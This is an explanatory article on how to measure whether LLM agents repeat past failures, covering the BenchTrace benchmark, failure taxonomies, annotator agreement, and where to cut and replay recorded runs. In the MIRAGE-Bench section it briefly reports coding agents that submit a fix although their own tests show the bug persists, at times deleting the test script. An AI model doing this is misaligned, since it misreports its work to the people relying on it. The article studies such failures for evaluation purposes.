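# Measuring whether LLM agents repeat past failures

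## What it means for an agent to repeat a past failure

An LLM agent is a system that pursues a goal set by a user, using a large language model (LLM) to reason and plan, and tools or interfaces to act. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) gives roughly this definition and adds that each action returns feedback, which informs the agent's later decisions. Such agents browse websites, edit spreadsheets, write software and play games.

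LLM agents make mistakes, and many have some record of them, such as the transcript of the current run, a store of earlier runs, or notes the agent wrote afterwards. Developers keep these records in the hope that agents will not fail the same way twice, but agents often do repeat their failures. Measuring how often is difficult, partly because repeating a failure can mean several things, and partly because the usual measure of an agent, whether it finished the task, is only loosely related to whether it repeated a failure in any of these senses.

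### An example from a text game

Text adventure games are a convenient example because the player types each action and the game prints the result. *EvoTest* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that gets stuck in *Detective*, a game from the Jericho collection, which researchers use to test agents. The agent types GO WEST where no exit leads west, the game prints "You can't go that way", and the agent types GO WEST again. Suppose the message appears at step 12 and the first pointless repeat comes at step 13.

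An episode is one complete run of the agent on the game. A step is one action and the observation it returns, so GO WEST and the refusal together make up step 12. The trajectory is the ordered list of steps. A recorded episode is one that somebody has stored so that others can inspect or replay it.

A failure mode is a kind of mistake that occurs in many episodes, such as repeating a command that the game has just rejected. A failure instance is a single occurrence, such as the GO WEST at step 13 of this episode. The GO WEST at step 12 is hardly a mistake, since players find out whether an exit exists by trying it. The mistake at step 13 is also an operational error, which is a wrong action at a single step. A strategic error is a planning fault that shows only over a range of steps, such as circling between two rooms.

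### The same run, the next attempt, another task

Repeating a mistake may mean making it again later in the same episode, as when an agent reads the refusal at step 12 and types GO WEST again at step 13. Small models do this quite often. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested six models of at most 1.7 billion parameters at points where a particular faulty call was possible. Before the attempt, the model's most probable output never matched that call. Once the transcript contained the call and its error message, the output matched it token for token on 19% of items. Stronger models rarely loop this way. *TIDE* (2026) defines a loop ratio, the share of an agent's actions that repeat a cycle it has just completed without progress. The ratio was 32.0% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct in a grid game called FrozenLake, and no higher than 0.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro in any of five environments.

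The question may instead be whether an agent repeats a failure on a later attempt at the same task. He et al. have an agent play one Jericho game several times, resetting the game to an identical starting state each time, so that any lasting improvement has to come from what the agent carried over. In *Detective*, a repeated failure would be trying west again in the same room on the second playthrough. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues, 2026) took 185 tasks that an agent had already failed and measured how it did over three further encounters with each. Of the tasks that the unmodified agent solved at the first encounter, it solved 42.9% again at both the second and the third. Training each lesson into a small add-on to the model's weights raised the figure to 67.3%. These percentages measure how long a correction lasts, which is related to, but different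 from, whether the agent repeats a mistake, because an agent can fail a task again for an entirely new reason.

An agent can also repeat a failure on a different task. *ProbeAgent* (2026) describes a procedure that starts from an observed failure and builds new tasks in which the same error could happen. If an agent analysed a CSV file and forgot to save the result, the new task might be to query a JSON database and save the result. The agent repeats the failure only if it again forgets to save, not if it makes a different error such as a wrong calculation.

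A looser approach is to search a long run for failures that resemble one another. *DeepEdu-F* (2026) examines a run of 500 tasks with 142 verified failures and finds that 115 of them (81.0%) were followed by at least one related failure, even though the agent was adapting throughout. It counts two failures as related if an embedding model gives their written diagnoses a similarity above 0.8. Failures on the same family of tasks tend to have similar diagnoses whatever the agent has learned, so the 81.0% is better evidence that failures cluster than that the agent failed to apply any particular lesson.

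An agent can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. A model that never loops within an episode may still start every episode with the same wrong turn because it retains nothing from the last one. A note that a room in *Detective* has no western exit helps an agent when it replays that game, but not when it plays *Zork*. The meaning of "the same mistake" also broadens across these questions, from repeating a command in the same room to making the same kind of mistake in a place the agent has never seen.

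### Why task scores leave the matter open

Agents often succeed after making mistakes. *Prefix Executability* (2026) reports 200 episodes in which an agent built on Llama-4 Maverick attempted function-calling tasks. The agent succeeded in 148 episodes, and in 138 of those it had made an invalid step along the way. In a typical repair, the agent tries to delete a contact without the required identifier, the system refuses, and the agent looks up the identifier and then deletes the contact. Similarly, Duan and colleagues found that computer-use and web agents recovered without outside help from 725 of 1,403 errors across 1,259 runs. An agent could therefore make the same invalid call in every episode and still have a perfect success rate, provided it repaired the call every time.

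An agent can also avoid its old mistake and still fail. *EmbodiedMemory-Bench* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) puts agents in simulated homes and gives them a history in which some action has already failed. In one example, the top drawer was locked, and the later task requires the agent to use the bottom drawer. Alongside success, the paper reports an error recurrence rate, roughly the share of memory-dependent decisions at which the agent repeats a known error. On this family of tasks, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 51.0% of episodes and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini in 19.0%, while their recurrence rates were 20.2% and 17.5%. With 263 episodes, the 2.7-point gap in recurrence is too small to show that the larger model repeats errors more often, but its 32-point lead in success came with no visible reduction in repeated errors. Most of the smaller model's failures on these tasks were failures of reasoning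 about the situation. An agent can avoid the locked drawer and still not work out which drawer to use.

### Why rerunning the task is a poor test

When an agent runs a task again, it may never reach the point where it made the earlier mistake. Watching the rerun for that mistake, instead of relying on the score, therefore may not show whether the agent would repeat it.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 trajectories of agents repairing software for *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), with repeated runs of the same agent on the same task. The runs they compared diverged within about the first 1% of the trajectory, even at temperature 0, which in theory makes a model's output deterministic. In one pair, the two runs shared their first 93 tokens of reasoning, then one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". Their first searches differed, and only one of the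 runs fixed the bug.

A second playthrough of *Detective* can drift in the same way. The agent might turn east early on, or die, and never enter the room without a western exit. A tester who then records the absence of GO WEST in that room as a lesson learned is mistaken, because the agent had no chance to repeat the failure. This measurement error may not average out over many runs. A method that gets the agent killed early will produce few repeats of late-game mistakes, while a better method takes the agent into more of the situations where it used to fail.

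### What BenchTrace does instead

Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem in *BenchTrace* by cutting a recorded episode (a "snapshot") just before the failure and having the agent continue from there, so that it always faces the situation in which the failure can occur. They also object that, with reruns, an agent learning from its own episodes gets whatever failures it happens to encounter. With a library of recorded failures, the tester can choose which ones the agent learns from and give the same ones to every agent under comparison.

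The library holds 1,821 recorded episodes from six task environments, and Huang and colleagues built 3,564 test cases from it.

| Environment | What the agent does | Recorded episodes | Mean steps | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jericho | Plays text adventure games | 242 | 95.8 | 471 |
| AlfWorld | Does household chores in a simulated home | 451 | 44.2 | 465 |
| BabyAI | Finds its way around a grid | 446 | 106.8 | 1,183 |
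| ScienceWorld | Carries out science experiments | 275 | 82.9 | 830 |
| Bundled Web Shopping | Shops for sets of products | 316 | 6.0 | 405 |
| Group Travel Planning | Plans trips for groups | 91 | 6.5 | 210 |

The episodes come from several models and agent designs, and human annotators helped when an agent stopped improving. This mixture greatly increased coverage. On Jericho, a single agent met 886 failure instances on its own, while the full collection contains 1,785. BabyAI supplies a third of the test cases, so any figure pooled over all six environments gives it more weight.

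A test follows a fixed order. In the *Detective* episode, the tester first labels the GO WEST at step 13 as the target failure, the one the agent might repeat. The tester then chooses the last step to keep, called the truncation point, which here is step 12. The steps up to and including it form the prefix. The tester then restores the game to its state at that point.

The agent must also learn about the past failure, so it receives a signal episode, which contains a failure of the same mode, and often some noise episodes, which do not. The agent then runs, and its actions from step 13 onwards are the continuation. A recurrence detector, which may be a fixed rule or a judge, checks whether the target failure occurs in the continuation. The failure avoidance rate (FAR) is the share of test cases in which the target failure does not recur, and the failure repeat count (FRC) is the average number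 of times it recurs.

The signal episode can be the episode under test, another episode of the same game, or an episode of a different game. BenchTrace therefore covers both later attempts at the same task and transfer to a new task, and a tester has to distinguish the two when interpreting a pooled FAR.

A separate part of the benchmark tests the model on recorded episodes instead of having it act, with 4,391 questions on whether an episode contains a failure, where the failure is and what caused it. The two models in the study, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B, got all three right for fewer than 30% of episodes. Both are far behind the models of December 2026, so their results are useful mainly for showing how the measures behave.

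### What the compared agents remember, and how they scored

Huang and colleagues ran seven agent frameworks, the software that assembles a model's prompt and manages its memory. None of them changes the model's weights, so they differ in what they keep between episodes. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) divide this material into records of what happened, called trajectories, and abstractions the agent infers from them, such as rules, summaries and skills. A wrong abstraction can mislead the agent in every later task that retrieves it. Keeping both kinds is not reliably better than keeping one. On ScienceWorld with Llama-4-Scout, an agent that stored only trajectories succeeded on 20.0% of new tasks, while one that stored both succeeded on 7.2%. With Gemma-4-31B-it, the agent that stored only trajectories succeeded on 51.7% and the one that stored both on 56.3%.

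The table gives each framework's memory and its results on Jericho with Qwen3-32B. The score is the agent's average progress through the game, as a percentage.

| Framework | What it keeps between episodes | Score | FAR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | Nothing | 23.5 | 30.1 |
| RAG (retrieval-augmented generation) | Old episodes, which it looks up by similarity | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| ReMem | Old episodes, with a reasoning step to manage them | 23.8 | 43.1 |
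| MemRL | Old episodes, which it picks by their estimated value | 24.5 | 31.8 |
| Reflexion | Written lessons from its own failures | 23.0 | 31.9 |
| EvoTest | A memory of past play and a rewritten prompt | 23.2 | 38.1 |
| AutoSkill | A library of skills in successive versions | 23.6 | 30.8 |

The scores are within 2 points of each other, while FAR ranges from 29.0% to 43.1%. RAG has the best score and the lowest FAR. Someone choosing by score would pick RAG over ReMem, even though RAG repeated the target failure in 71% of test cases and ReMem in 57%. The two measures disagree even more sharply on BabyAI, where ReMem has both the best score and the lowest FAR. It won 33.5% of games, far more than any other framework, but its FAR was 14.6%.

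Huang and colleagues attribute the flat Jericho scores to the difficulty of the games. Points come only after a long run of correct moves, so an agent can stop making a particular mistake and still gain no points. They argue that avoiding the mistake is still worth measuring. That seems right, but an agent that typed LOOK until the game ended would also avoid GO WEST without having learned anything useful, so FAR is better read alongside the score than in place of it. ReAct carries nothing over from earlier episodes and still avoided the target failure in 30.1% of cases, so MemRL's 31.8% is very weak evidence that its memory helped.

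## Labelling the past failure as operational or strategic

Before testing whether an agent repeats a failure, the tester has to write down the failure's step numbers, its failure mode, and its class (operational or strategic). The step numbers determine where to cut the recorded episode, the failure mode determines which other episodes can serve as signal or noise, and the class determines how to judge whether the failure has happened again.

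### What a failure record contains

Huang and colleagues store each failure in BenchTrace as a short structured entry. The table shows what an entry might look like for the repeated GO WEST at step 13 of the *Detective* run.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Failure mode | Feedback blindness (operational) |
| Step range | 13 to 13 |
| Location | The room without a western exit |
| Cause | The agent repeated GO WEST although the game had just refused it |
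| Correct action | Try an exit that the room description mentions |
| Core or marginal | Marginal, if the agent moved on at step 14 |

The step range includes both ends. BenchTrace numbers steps from 0, so its files would list the same failure as step 12. A tester who assumed the numbering started from 1 would cut the episode before the first GO WEST. The restarted agent would then never have seen the refusal, so its first GO WEST would be a reasonable try.

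Annotators have to state both what the agent did wrong and what it should have done. "The agent got stuck" is a poor entry because nobody could use it to recognise a recurrence. Even a precise cause is a hypothesis drawn from one run. When *ProbeAgent* tested 119 such explanations in new tasks, 48 did not reproduce in any of them.

A core failure directly caused the episode to fail or prevented a significant gain in score. A marginal failure is a real error that had little effect on the outcome, perhaps because the agent recovered from it. Annotators may mark at most three core failures per episode. They should favour early failures, which can prevent the agent from reaching the rest of a game, and mark fewer when in doubt. If the agent in the example had typed GO WEST until the episode ended, the failure would be core.

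Most errors in a failed run are not the reason it failed. In *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), three annotators marked every local error in 50 failed runs and found 381, or 7.62 per run. Only one error in each run was critical, meaning the earliest error whose correction would have turned the run into a success. Of the other 331, the agents later repaired 205 (61.9%), and 104 lasted until the end. The remaining 22 were never corrected but did no harm, as when an agent miscounted four search results as two and nothing later depended on the count. If a tester picked an error at random from these runs, more than half the time it would be one the agent had repaired unaided. Testing whether an agent repeats such errors may be worthwhile where every wasted step costs money, but it does not show whether the agent repeats the mistakes that make it fail.

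### Three classes and seven Jericho modes

Huang and colleagues sort failures into three classes. A system failure is an action in the wrong format, such as an empty line. An operational failure occurs at a single step, while a strategic failure spans a range of steps. Each class contains several failure modes, which differ between environments. Group Travel Planning has four modes and ScienceWorld has fifteen. The taxonomy for Jericho lists seven, although the paper's summary statistics count six. In the table, a milestone is a point of progress that a known solution (a walkthrough) reaches in a known number of steps.

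| Class | Mode | What the agent does | Step range to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Format | Gives a malformed action: empty, several lines long, far too long or containing stray code | The step with the malformed action |
| Strategic | Loop | Repeats the same action in the same room during a stretch without progress | From the first repeated pair of room and action to the end of the loop |
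| Strategic | Route inefficiency | Takes more than twice as many steps between two milestones as the walkthrough | From one milestone to the next |
| Strategic | Unexplored direction | Never tries an exit that the game has mentioned, over several visits | From the first visit without trying the exit to the end of the episode |
| Operational | Feedback blindness | Repeats an action after negative feedback on it | The first repeat after the feedback |
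| Operational | Perception error | Enters the right room for a milestone but never attempts the right action | The first step in which it enters that room |
| Operational | Decision error | Tries the right action at the wrong time, or the right verb on the wrong object | The step with the incorrect attempt |

In some of these modes, the marked step is not itself a mistake. In a perception error, the agent was right to enter the room but never tried the right action afterwards, which an annotator can only know from the rest of the episode. The mode counts as operational because it is recorded at a single step, but the evidence for it is as spread out as it is for a strategic error. Route inefficiency depends on a threshold. If the walkthrough takes 10 steps, an agent has failed if it takes 21 steps but not if it takes 19.

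These class names do not correspond to those in other papers. *UniACE* (2026) also divides agent failures into two classes, but its "decision-level" failures include invalid tool calls, and its "execution-level" failures are timeouts, exhausted turn limits and context overflows.

### Cases on the boundary

Suppose the agent types GO WEST at every step from 12 to 16 and the game rejects the command each time. Step 13 is feedback blindness, an operational error, because the agent repeated an action after negative feedback. Steps 13 to 16 are also a loop, a strategic error, because the agent repeated the same action in the same room without progress. The annotators' instructions make perception errors and decision errors mutually exclusive for the same milestone, but contain no such rule for feedback blindness and loops. Two annotators could therefore follow the definitions and record different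 errors. *Sentry* (2026) separates invalid actions from failures of progress, and these commands would fit its label "repetition or looping", which covers identical actions that yield no new information.

The two modes are easier to separate in other cases. An agent that types LOOK ten times is looping, but it has received no feedback to stop. An agent that tries GO WEST, makes progress elsewhere and tries GO WEST again in the same room forty steps later has ignored feedback without looping.

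*ROBOTOUILLE* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Leong and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop that is clearly strategic. A GPT-4o agent in a simulated kitchen was trying to cook chicken when every stove was occupied. It picked up bread from a stove to make room, then put the bread back to free its hands, and kept repeating the two moves. The simulator allowed every move, so no single step stands out as the error.

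A workable rule is to label an error operational if the observation just before an action already shows that the action is wrong. The error's step is the first such action. If each action looks reasonable and only the sequence is wasteful, the error is strategic. Under this rule, the repeated GO WEST is operational and the bread example is strategic. A tester could choose a different rule, but should settle on it before labelling begins.

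A single action can also carry out a bad plan. Huang and colleagues reproduce one agent's notes on *Detective*, in which the restaurant is described as a death trap and the mayor's home as the place to go first. An agent that plans to start at the restaurant may die in a single step. Classified by the number of steps, this error is operational, even though the plan is at fault.

Research on human error often divides errors by cause instead. *Learning from errors and failure in educational contexts* summarises the psychologist James Reason's scheme, in which slips and lapses are failures to carry out an adequate plan, while mistakes come from choosing the wrong aim or the wrong means. Going to the restaurant first would be a mistake in this sense.

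To classify a failure by cause, the tester has to know what the agent was planning, usually by reading its written reasoning. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues do this when an agent uses an ingredient it has not prepared. If the agent reasoned that the ingredient was ready, they label the failure a misreading of the state. If it never considered preparation, they label it a misunderstanding of the goal. When a run contains several faults, they choose the one that finally stopped the agent. Qi and colleagues record which instruction or earlier fact each error contradicts and whether it surfaced in planning, reasoning, action, observation or verification. A bad plan and the action that carries it out can therefore count as one error.

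### How alike two failures must be

BenchTrace uses a narrower criterion for a repeated failure when building its library than when pairing signal episodes with test cases. For the library, Huang and colleagues discarded episodes that only repeated a loop they already had between the same two rooms, and looked for loops elsewhere. For pairing, the same failure mode is enough, even if the episodes come from different games. An agent could see a repeated GO WEST in one game and then face a test on a repeated OPEN DOOR in another.

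The criterion in the kitchen study lies between these. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues count a repeat when the agent breaks a rule, recovers, and later breaks it again with the same action at the same type of station. For example, one rule is that a station in use can hold only one item. If an agent breaks this rule at a cutting board, breaking it later at another cutting board counts as a repeat, but breaking it next while cooking at a stove does not.

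They applied this to failed runs in which the agent had recovered from breaking a rule. There was no repeat in 9 of 10 such runs in tasks without cooking delays, and in 12 of 21 in tasks with delays. These counts combine agents that broke no further rule with agents that broke the same rule at a different type of station, so we can't tell from them how many more repeats a broader criterion would find. The distinction probably matters more in tasks with delays, which use stoves, fryers and sinks as well as cutting boards.

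*DeepEdu-F* compares written diagnoses instead of the actions themselves. It matches diagnoses using a cosine similarity threshold of 0.8, where 1 means the vectors for two texts point in the same direction. By this loose criterion, 81.0% of the 142 failures had at least one later failure with a similar diagnosis, 73 had at least five, and 17 had at least twenty. Some of these matches may reflect only similar tasks, and a language model wrote the diagnoses, so any stock phrases in them would also raise the similarity. People could check this by judging a sample of pairs from either side of the threshold.

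What counts as a repeat depends on what the agent should have learned from the failure. If the lesson is that one room has no western exit, only another attempt to go west in that room counts. If the lesson is to heed refusals, repeating OPEN DOOR after it was refused counts too. A broader criterion can only add matches, so repeat rates from studies with different criteria are not comparable.

### Who assigns the labels, and how far they agree

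Huang and colleagues first had people read a small batch of episodes and identify common failure modes. They turned these modes into rule-based detectors, which filtered the candidate episodes and produced draft labels. Two AI annotators, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, then each received the episodes with their draft labels. They corrected the labels, removed false alarms, added missed failures and could propose new modes. If either annotator labelled a failure as core, a human expert resolved any conflict over its location, diagnosis or tier.

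This procedure saves a great deal of human reading, but because the expert resolves conflicts, a mistake that both annotators make may go unnoticed. The AI annotators still assign the marginal labels. Both annotators also start from the same draft, which may make them agree more than they would have independently.

Cohen's kappa measures how far two annotators agree beyond what chance would produce. If p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label, then

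κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement between annotators, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Suppose two annotators choose between "loop" and "feedback blindness", and each chooses "loop" 80% of the time. By chance, they would agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases. If they agree on 84%, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5.

To compare locations, Huang and colleagues match two failures if the steps shared by their ranges make up at least half of all the steps the two ranges cover. They then compute F1, which is twice the number of matched pairs divided by the total number of failures the two annotators marked.

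| Environment | Number of modes | Agreement on mode (κ) | Agreement on location (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI | 9 | 0.230 | 0.525 |
| Jericho | 6 | 0.297 | 0.645 |
| AlfWorld | 9 | 0.403 | 0.732 |
| Group Travel Planning | 4 | 0.433 | 0.533 |
| ScienceWorld | 15 | 0.525 | 0.506 |
| Bundled Web Shopping | 7 | 0.641 | 0.714 |

Huang and colleagues call agreement generally high, apart from failure mode on Jericho and BabyAI. That description is generous by two common scales for reading kappa, both given in *Inter-rater Reliability of 4-Item Arterial Doppler Waveform Classification System*, a medical study. The BabyAI figure is "fair" on one scale and "minimal" on the other, which is stricter. Only web shopping reaches "substantial" on the first scale or "moderate" on the stricter one. The figures also cover only failures that both annotators called core, which leaves out disagreements over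 whether a failure was core.

The paper attributes the low kappa values on Jericho and BabyAI to more complex taxonomies. The number of modes cannot be the whole explanation, since ScienceWorld has the most modes and the second-highest kappa. Overlapping definitions, like those of loop and feedback blindness, seem a likelier cause. Results from the two models that answered questions about these episodes fit this explanation. On Jericho, a judge gave GPT-4.1's descriptions of failures an average score of 0.742 out of 1, but the model chose the annotated mode only 43.8% of the time.

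Studies in which people assign the labels report higher agreement than BenchTrace. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) also began with an AI draft, but two people then reviewed each failed run in full and settled every label, with kappa ranging from 0.78 to 0.94. *AgentRx* (2026), whose categories are mutually exclusive by design, reports near-perfect agreement among three annotators on 30 runs. Longer runs are harder to annotate. When Qi and colleagues asked three people to find the critical step, Fleiss' kappa, which allows more than two annotators, was 0.91 for runs averaging 29 steps and 0.67 for coding runs averaging 120. These studies and BenchTrace used different runs and labels, so the difference in agreement does not show that people are better annotators.

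### What a wrong label does to the test

If the target failure is a loop but is recorded as feedback blindness, the agent learns the wrong lesson from the signal episode and may learn the right one from loops in the supposed noise episodes. The tester may also apply the wrong detection rule.

An error in locating the failure shifts the cut. The matching rule above is strict for operational errors, since labels at step 13 and step 14 don't overlap, but it can count strategic labels as matching even when they differ widely. If one annotator marks an unexplored direction from step 41 to step 110 and another marks it from step 75 to step 110, the ranges share 36 of 70 steps and count as a match, although the two records would place the cut 34 steps apart.

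Locating a past failure correctly may help an agent little if it misdiagnoses the failure. Huang and colleagues grouped tests of operational failures by how well the model had answered questions about the signal episode. The failure avoidance rate (FAR) was 48.5% when the model had detected, located and diagnosed the failure correctly, and 37.3% in the other tests. Based on their group sizes, FAR was about 21% when the model had found the right steps but given the wrong diagnosis. The wrong diagnosis may not have caused the lower FAR, because the environments differ in how easy failures are to locate and how easy they are to avoid.

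Whether a failure is core is especially hard to judge by reading. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, restarted two coding agents many times from successive points in their own failed runs and measured how often they went on to succeed. If the labelled mistake caused the failure, the success rate should drop at that step. It did not drop for 66% of the labels from four AI judges, including GPT-6 Astra. A human annotator did not do much better, with no drop at 5 of the 10 labels tested. Restarting at a point chosen using the measured success rates raised expected success from 0.44 to 0.57, while restarting at a judge's label slightly lowered it.

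However, a label can be correct even without a drop in the success rate, because the rate just before a step already reflects the agent's tendency to make the mistake there. If an agent restarted before the fatal move into the restaurant nearly always walks in again, its success rate is about as low before the move as after it, and the measured drop is close to zero. This method is most likely to miss the failures that an agent repeats most reliably. A missing drop is evidence against a core label only if the restarted agent often does something else at that step.

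## Choosing where to cut the trajectory and restoring the environment

The default cut is just before the labelled failure, which is after step 12 in the *Detective* run. At that point the agent has the information it needs to avoid the mistake but has not yet made it.

### Cutting too early or too late

If the trajectory is cut too early, the agent may never reach the point where it failed, which is also the problem with rerunning the whole task. Suppose the agent is ten steps from the room where it made the mistake and has a 90% chance of staying on the recorded route at each step. It will reach the room in 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of runs. If it repeats the mistake in 80% of those runs, it will do so in only 28% of all runs. The failure avoidance rate (FAR) will be 72%, although the agent avoids the mistake only 20% of the time when it reaches the room. Games often have several routes to a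 room, so the error may be smaller in practice, but FAR will usually still be too high.

A late cut leaves the mistake in the prefix. If the prefix ends at step 13, the agent has already ignored the refusal once, so another GO WEST at step 14 shows only that it failed to stop. If the tester had restarted the agent one step earlier, it might never have ignored the refusal. The mistake in the transcript may also make the next one more likely, as Gumaan found with small models and faulty calls.

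### Failures without a clear first step

Operational errors usually have a natural place to cut, but it is not always just before the marked step. Huang and colleagues mark a perception error at the step where the agent enters the right room. A cut before that step leaves the agent outside, and it may go somewhere else. To test whether the agent overlooks the right action, the tester should keep the marked step and restart the agent inside the room. Route inefficiency has the same problem because its range begins with a successful step, the one that reaches a milestone.

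The "unexplored direction" mode is harder because the failure lasts from the first time the agent passes the exit to the end of the episode. Suppose the agent passes a northern exit at steps 41, 58 and 75, never takes it, and runs out of steps at 110. Passing the exit at step 41 is reasonable, since a sensible player might try east first. By step 75 the agent has clearly neglected the exit, but there is no single step at which passing it became a mistake.

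A prefix that ends at step 40 tests whether the agent tries the exit at some point in the next 70 steps, while one that ends at step 74 tests whether the agent turns to an exit it has already passed twice. Both are reasonable to measure, but they will give different values of FAR, so the tester should choose a rule for where to cut before running any agent and apply it to every case of that mode.

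A strategic error can also begin in a plan, well before any action looks wrong. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model trace the fault in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems back to its origin. Human annotators had already marked a decisive step in 88 of these runs. In 37 of those 88, the traced origin came before the decisive step, by a median of three steps, usually because a plan or a list of facts already contained the wrong assumption. Cutting just before the decisive step would leave the bad plan in the prefix and test whether the agent abandons it. To test whether the agent would make the same plan again, the tester has to cut before the agent wrote it.

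In ten of the 95 runs, no cut was early enough because a managing agent had handed the others a garbled or substituted task. Restarting those agents at any step would give them the same wrong task, so a second failure would not mean they had ignored a lesson.

### Decisive error, lock-in and first visible sign

Zhao and colleagues marked three points in each of 1,184 failed runs of coding agents working in a terminal. The decisive error is the one that determined the eventual failure. Lock-in is the point after which the agent never got back on course. The first visible sign is the first output, such as an error message, that reveals the problem. The median run length was 27 steps. At the median, the decisive error came at step 7, lock-in at about step 12, and the first visible sign at about step 16.

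These medians suggest that an agent typically has five steps to correct itself, but the median gap between decisive error and lock-in within a single run was only one step. There was no gap in 39% of runs, and in about 20% it was longer than ten steps. A visible sign sometimes appears before lock-in instead of after it. Only 72% of the failed runs produced an observable error signal, so a tester who always cut at the first visible sign would have to leave out the other 28%.

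One run shows what each cut would measure. An agent built on GPT-5 had to set up a website in a git repository. At step 2 it tried to change into the repository's directory. The command failed without printing anything, so the agent assumed it had worked. By step 6 the agent was committed to building the site in the wrong directory, and it kept writing pages there until step 23, when git reported that the directory was not a repository.

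| Last step kept | Situation at the restart | What the continuation measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent has not yet tried to enter the repository | Whether it makes the mistake again |
| 6 | It is working in the wrong directory and has seen no error message | Whether it questions its own assumption without a prompt |
| 23 | Git has just reported the problem | Whether it understands the message and repairs the work |

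Only the first cut can give a FAR for the original mistake. An agent that always made the mistake but always fixed it after git reported a problem could do badly at the first cut and well at step 23.

The tester also has to choose where to make the first cut. The mistake was assuming that a silent command had succeeded, and an agent can make it only after a command has failed silently. An agent restarted after step 1 might type a different command and never encounter a silent failure. If the lesson is to check the current directory before building anything, the tester should keep step 2 as well, just as the *Detective* prefix keeps the first GO WEST.

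Lock-in describes what happened in one run and does not prove that recovery was impossible. An agent restarted after step 23 could still find the repository and copy the pages into it. Finding lock-in points also requires the whole run. When Zhao and colleagues showed another model only the beginning of a run and asked whether the lock-in point had passed, the model caught at most 28.8% of the cases in which it had.

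### Benchmarks that cut after the mistake

*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) cuts trajectories late to study loops. It takes recorded runs in which an agent kept repeating an ineffective action, such as clicking a link that did not exist, and cuts them at the third repetition and again at the sixth. A model then receives the transcript up to the cut and proposes the next action. It scores 2 if it recognises the repetition and tries something else, 1 if it tries something else without showing that it has noticed, and 0 if it repeats the action.

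Among the models that could process all the test cases, the share of cases scored 0 ranged from 22.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 59.1% for Llama 3.1 70B. These figures measure whether a model escapes a loop already under way. A model that hardly ever starts a loop could still score badly when a tester places it in one, so the percentages are not comparable with a FAR for loops.

For a different failure, Zhang and colleagues cut before the mistake. Some coding agents submit a fix even though their own test output shows that the bug is still there. The prefix ends after the last test output and before the agent deletes its test script or submits, so the model can still avoid the mistake.

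MIRAGE-Bench never runs the proposed action, so the tester has no environment to restore and every model receives the same text. This works well for an error in a single action, but it cannot show what happens next. If a model decides to look for more information before answering, the test ends before the tester can see whether it finds any. Testing for a strategic error that takes 70 steps to appear requires a live environment.

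*Recovery-Bench* (2025) goes further by giving agents both the environment and the action history of a failed run, then testing whether they can complete the task from there. The results differ markedly from those for agents starting afresh. GPT-5 did comparatively badly on terminal tasks from a clean start but much better when it took over a failed run. The ability to recover from a mistake is useful, but it is weak evidence of whether the agent would have made the mistake itself.

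A higher success rate after a restart also does not show that the cut is in the right place, because restarting from a random step can raise it too. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) took tasks that a computer-use agent had failed and restarted the agent from four points: the beginning, the step before the error, a random earlier step, and a step chosen by a language model. The agent succeeded more often from each of the last three points than from the beginning, especially when it had only one or two attempts.

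### Loading a saved state or replaying the actions

A tester can restore the environment by loading a saved copy of its state, or by resetting it and replaying the recorded actions. Loading is quicker but requires a state saved during the original run. A BenchTrace snapshot lists what the agent observed and did at each step but doesn't contain the environment's state, so a tester who has only the dataset must reset *Detective* and send it the first twelve commands.

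Replay is reliable when the same actions always have the same effects. In a game that uses random numbers, the tester also has to restore the random seed. Desktop software is harder to replay because a window may open more slowly than it did the first time, so a recorded click may land before its button appears. Bang and colleagues wait ten seconds after every action to reduce this risk, so a 40-step prefix takes nearly seven minutes to replay.

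They still lost many cases. To build their main test set, they replayed each successful run three times and kept it only if all three replays succeeded. This retained an average of 64.4% of the candidate cases, with a range from 18% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B on one benchmark to 85% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on another. In the experiment with failed tasks, they retried a replay up to three times if it drifted from the recording and excluded the case if replay still failed, which left 83 cases.

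Excluding bad replays is better than testing an agent in the wrong situation, but the remaining cases may not be representative. Runs that depend on delicate timing are more likely to be excluded, and so are long runs, because each extra action is another chance for the replay to diverge from the original. Comparisons between agents also become unfair if different agents lose different cases. If a case fails to restart for one agent, the tester should therefore drop it for all of them and report how many cases were lost.

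The rule of three successful replays does not apply to a test of repeated failures, because that test starts from a run that failed. A replay may fail for a different reason than the original run, so the tester has to compare the two runs' observations step by step.

Environments with matching observations can still differ. For example, two desktops can look identical although a configuration file has changed on one of them. Bang and colleagues therefore use two criteria to judge whether an agent has returned the environment to an earlier state. The screens must match, and the remaining recorded actions must still complete the task. Requiring both is safer, because human annotators judged that the state had not been restored in 81.2% of a sample of cases where only one criterion held.

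The tester should restore the agent's settings as carefully as the environment, which includes keeping the temperature at whatever the agent normally uses. Bang and colleagues raised one model's temperature from 0 to 0.7 because at 0 it would repeat its old action after a restart. That makes sense for a study of how often new attempts succeed, but in a test of repeated failures it would remove some of the repetition the tester wants to measure.

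### Effects on outside services

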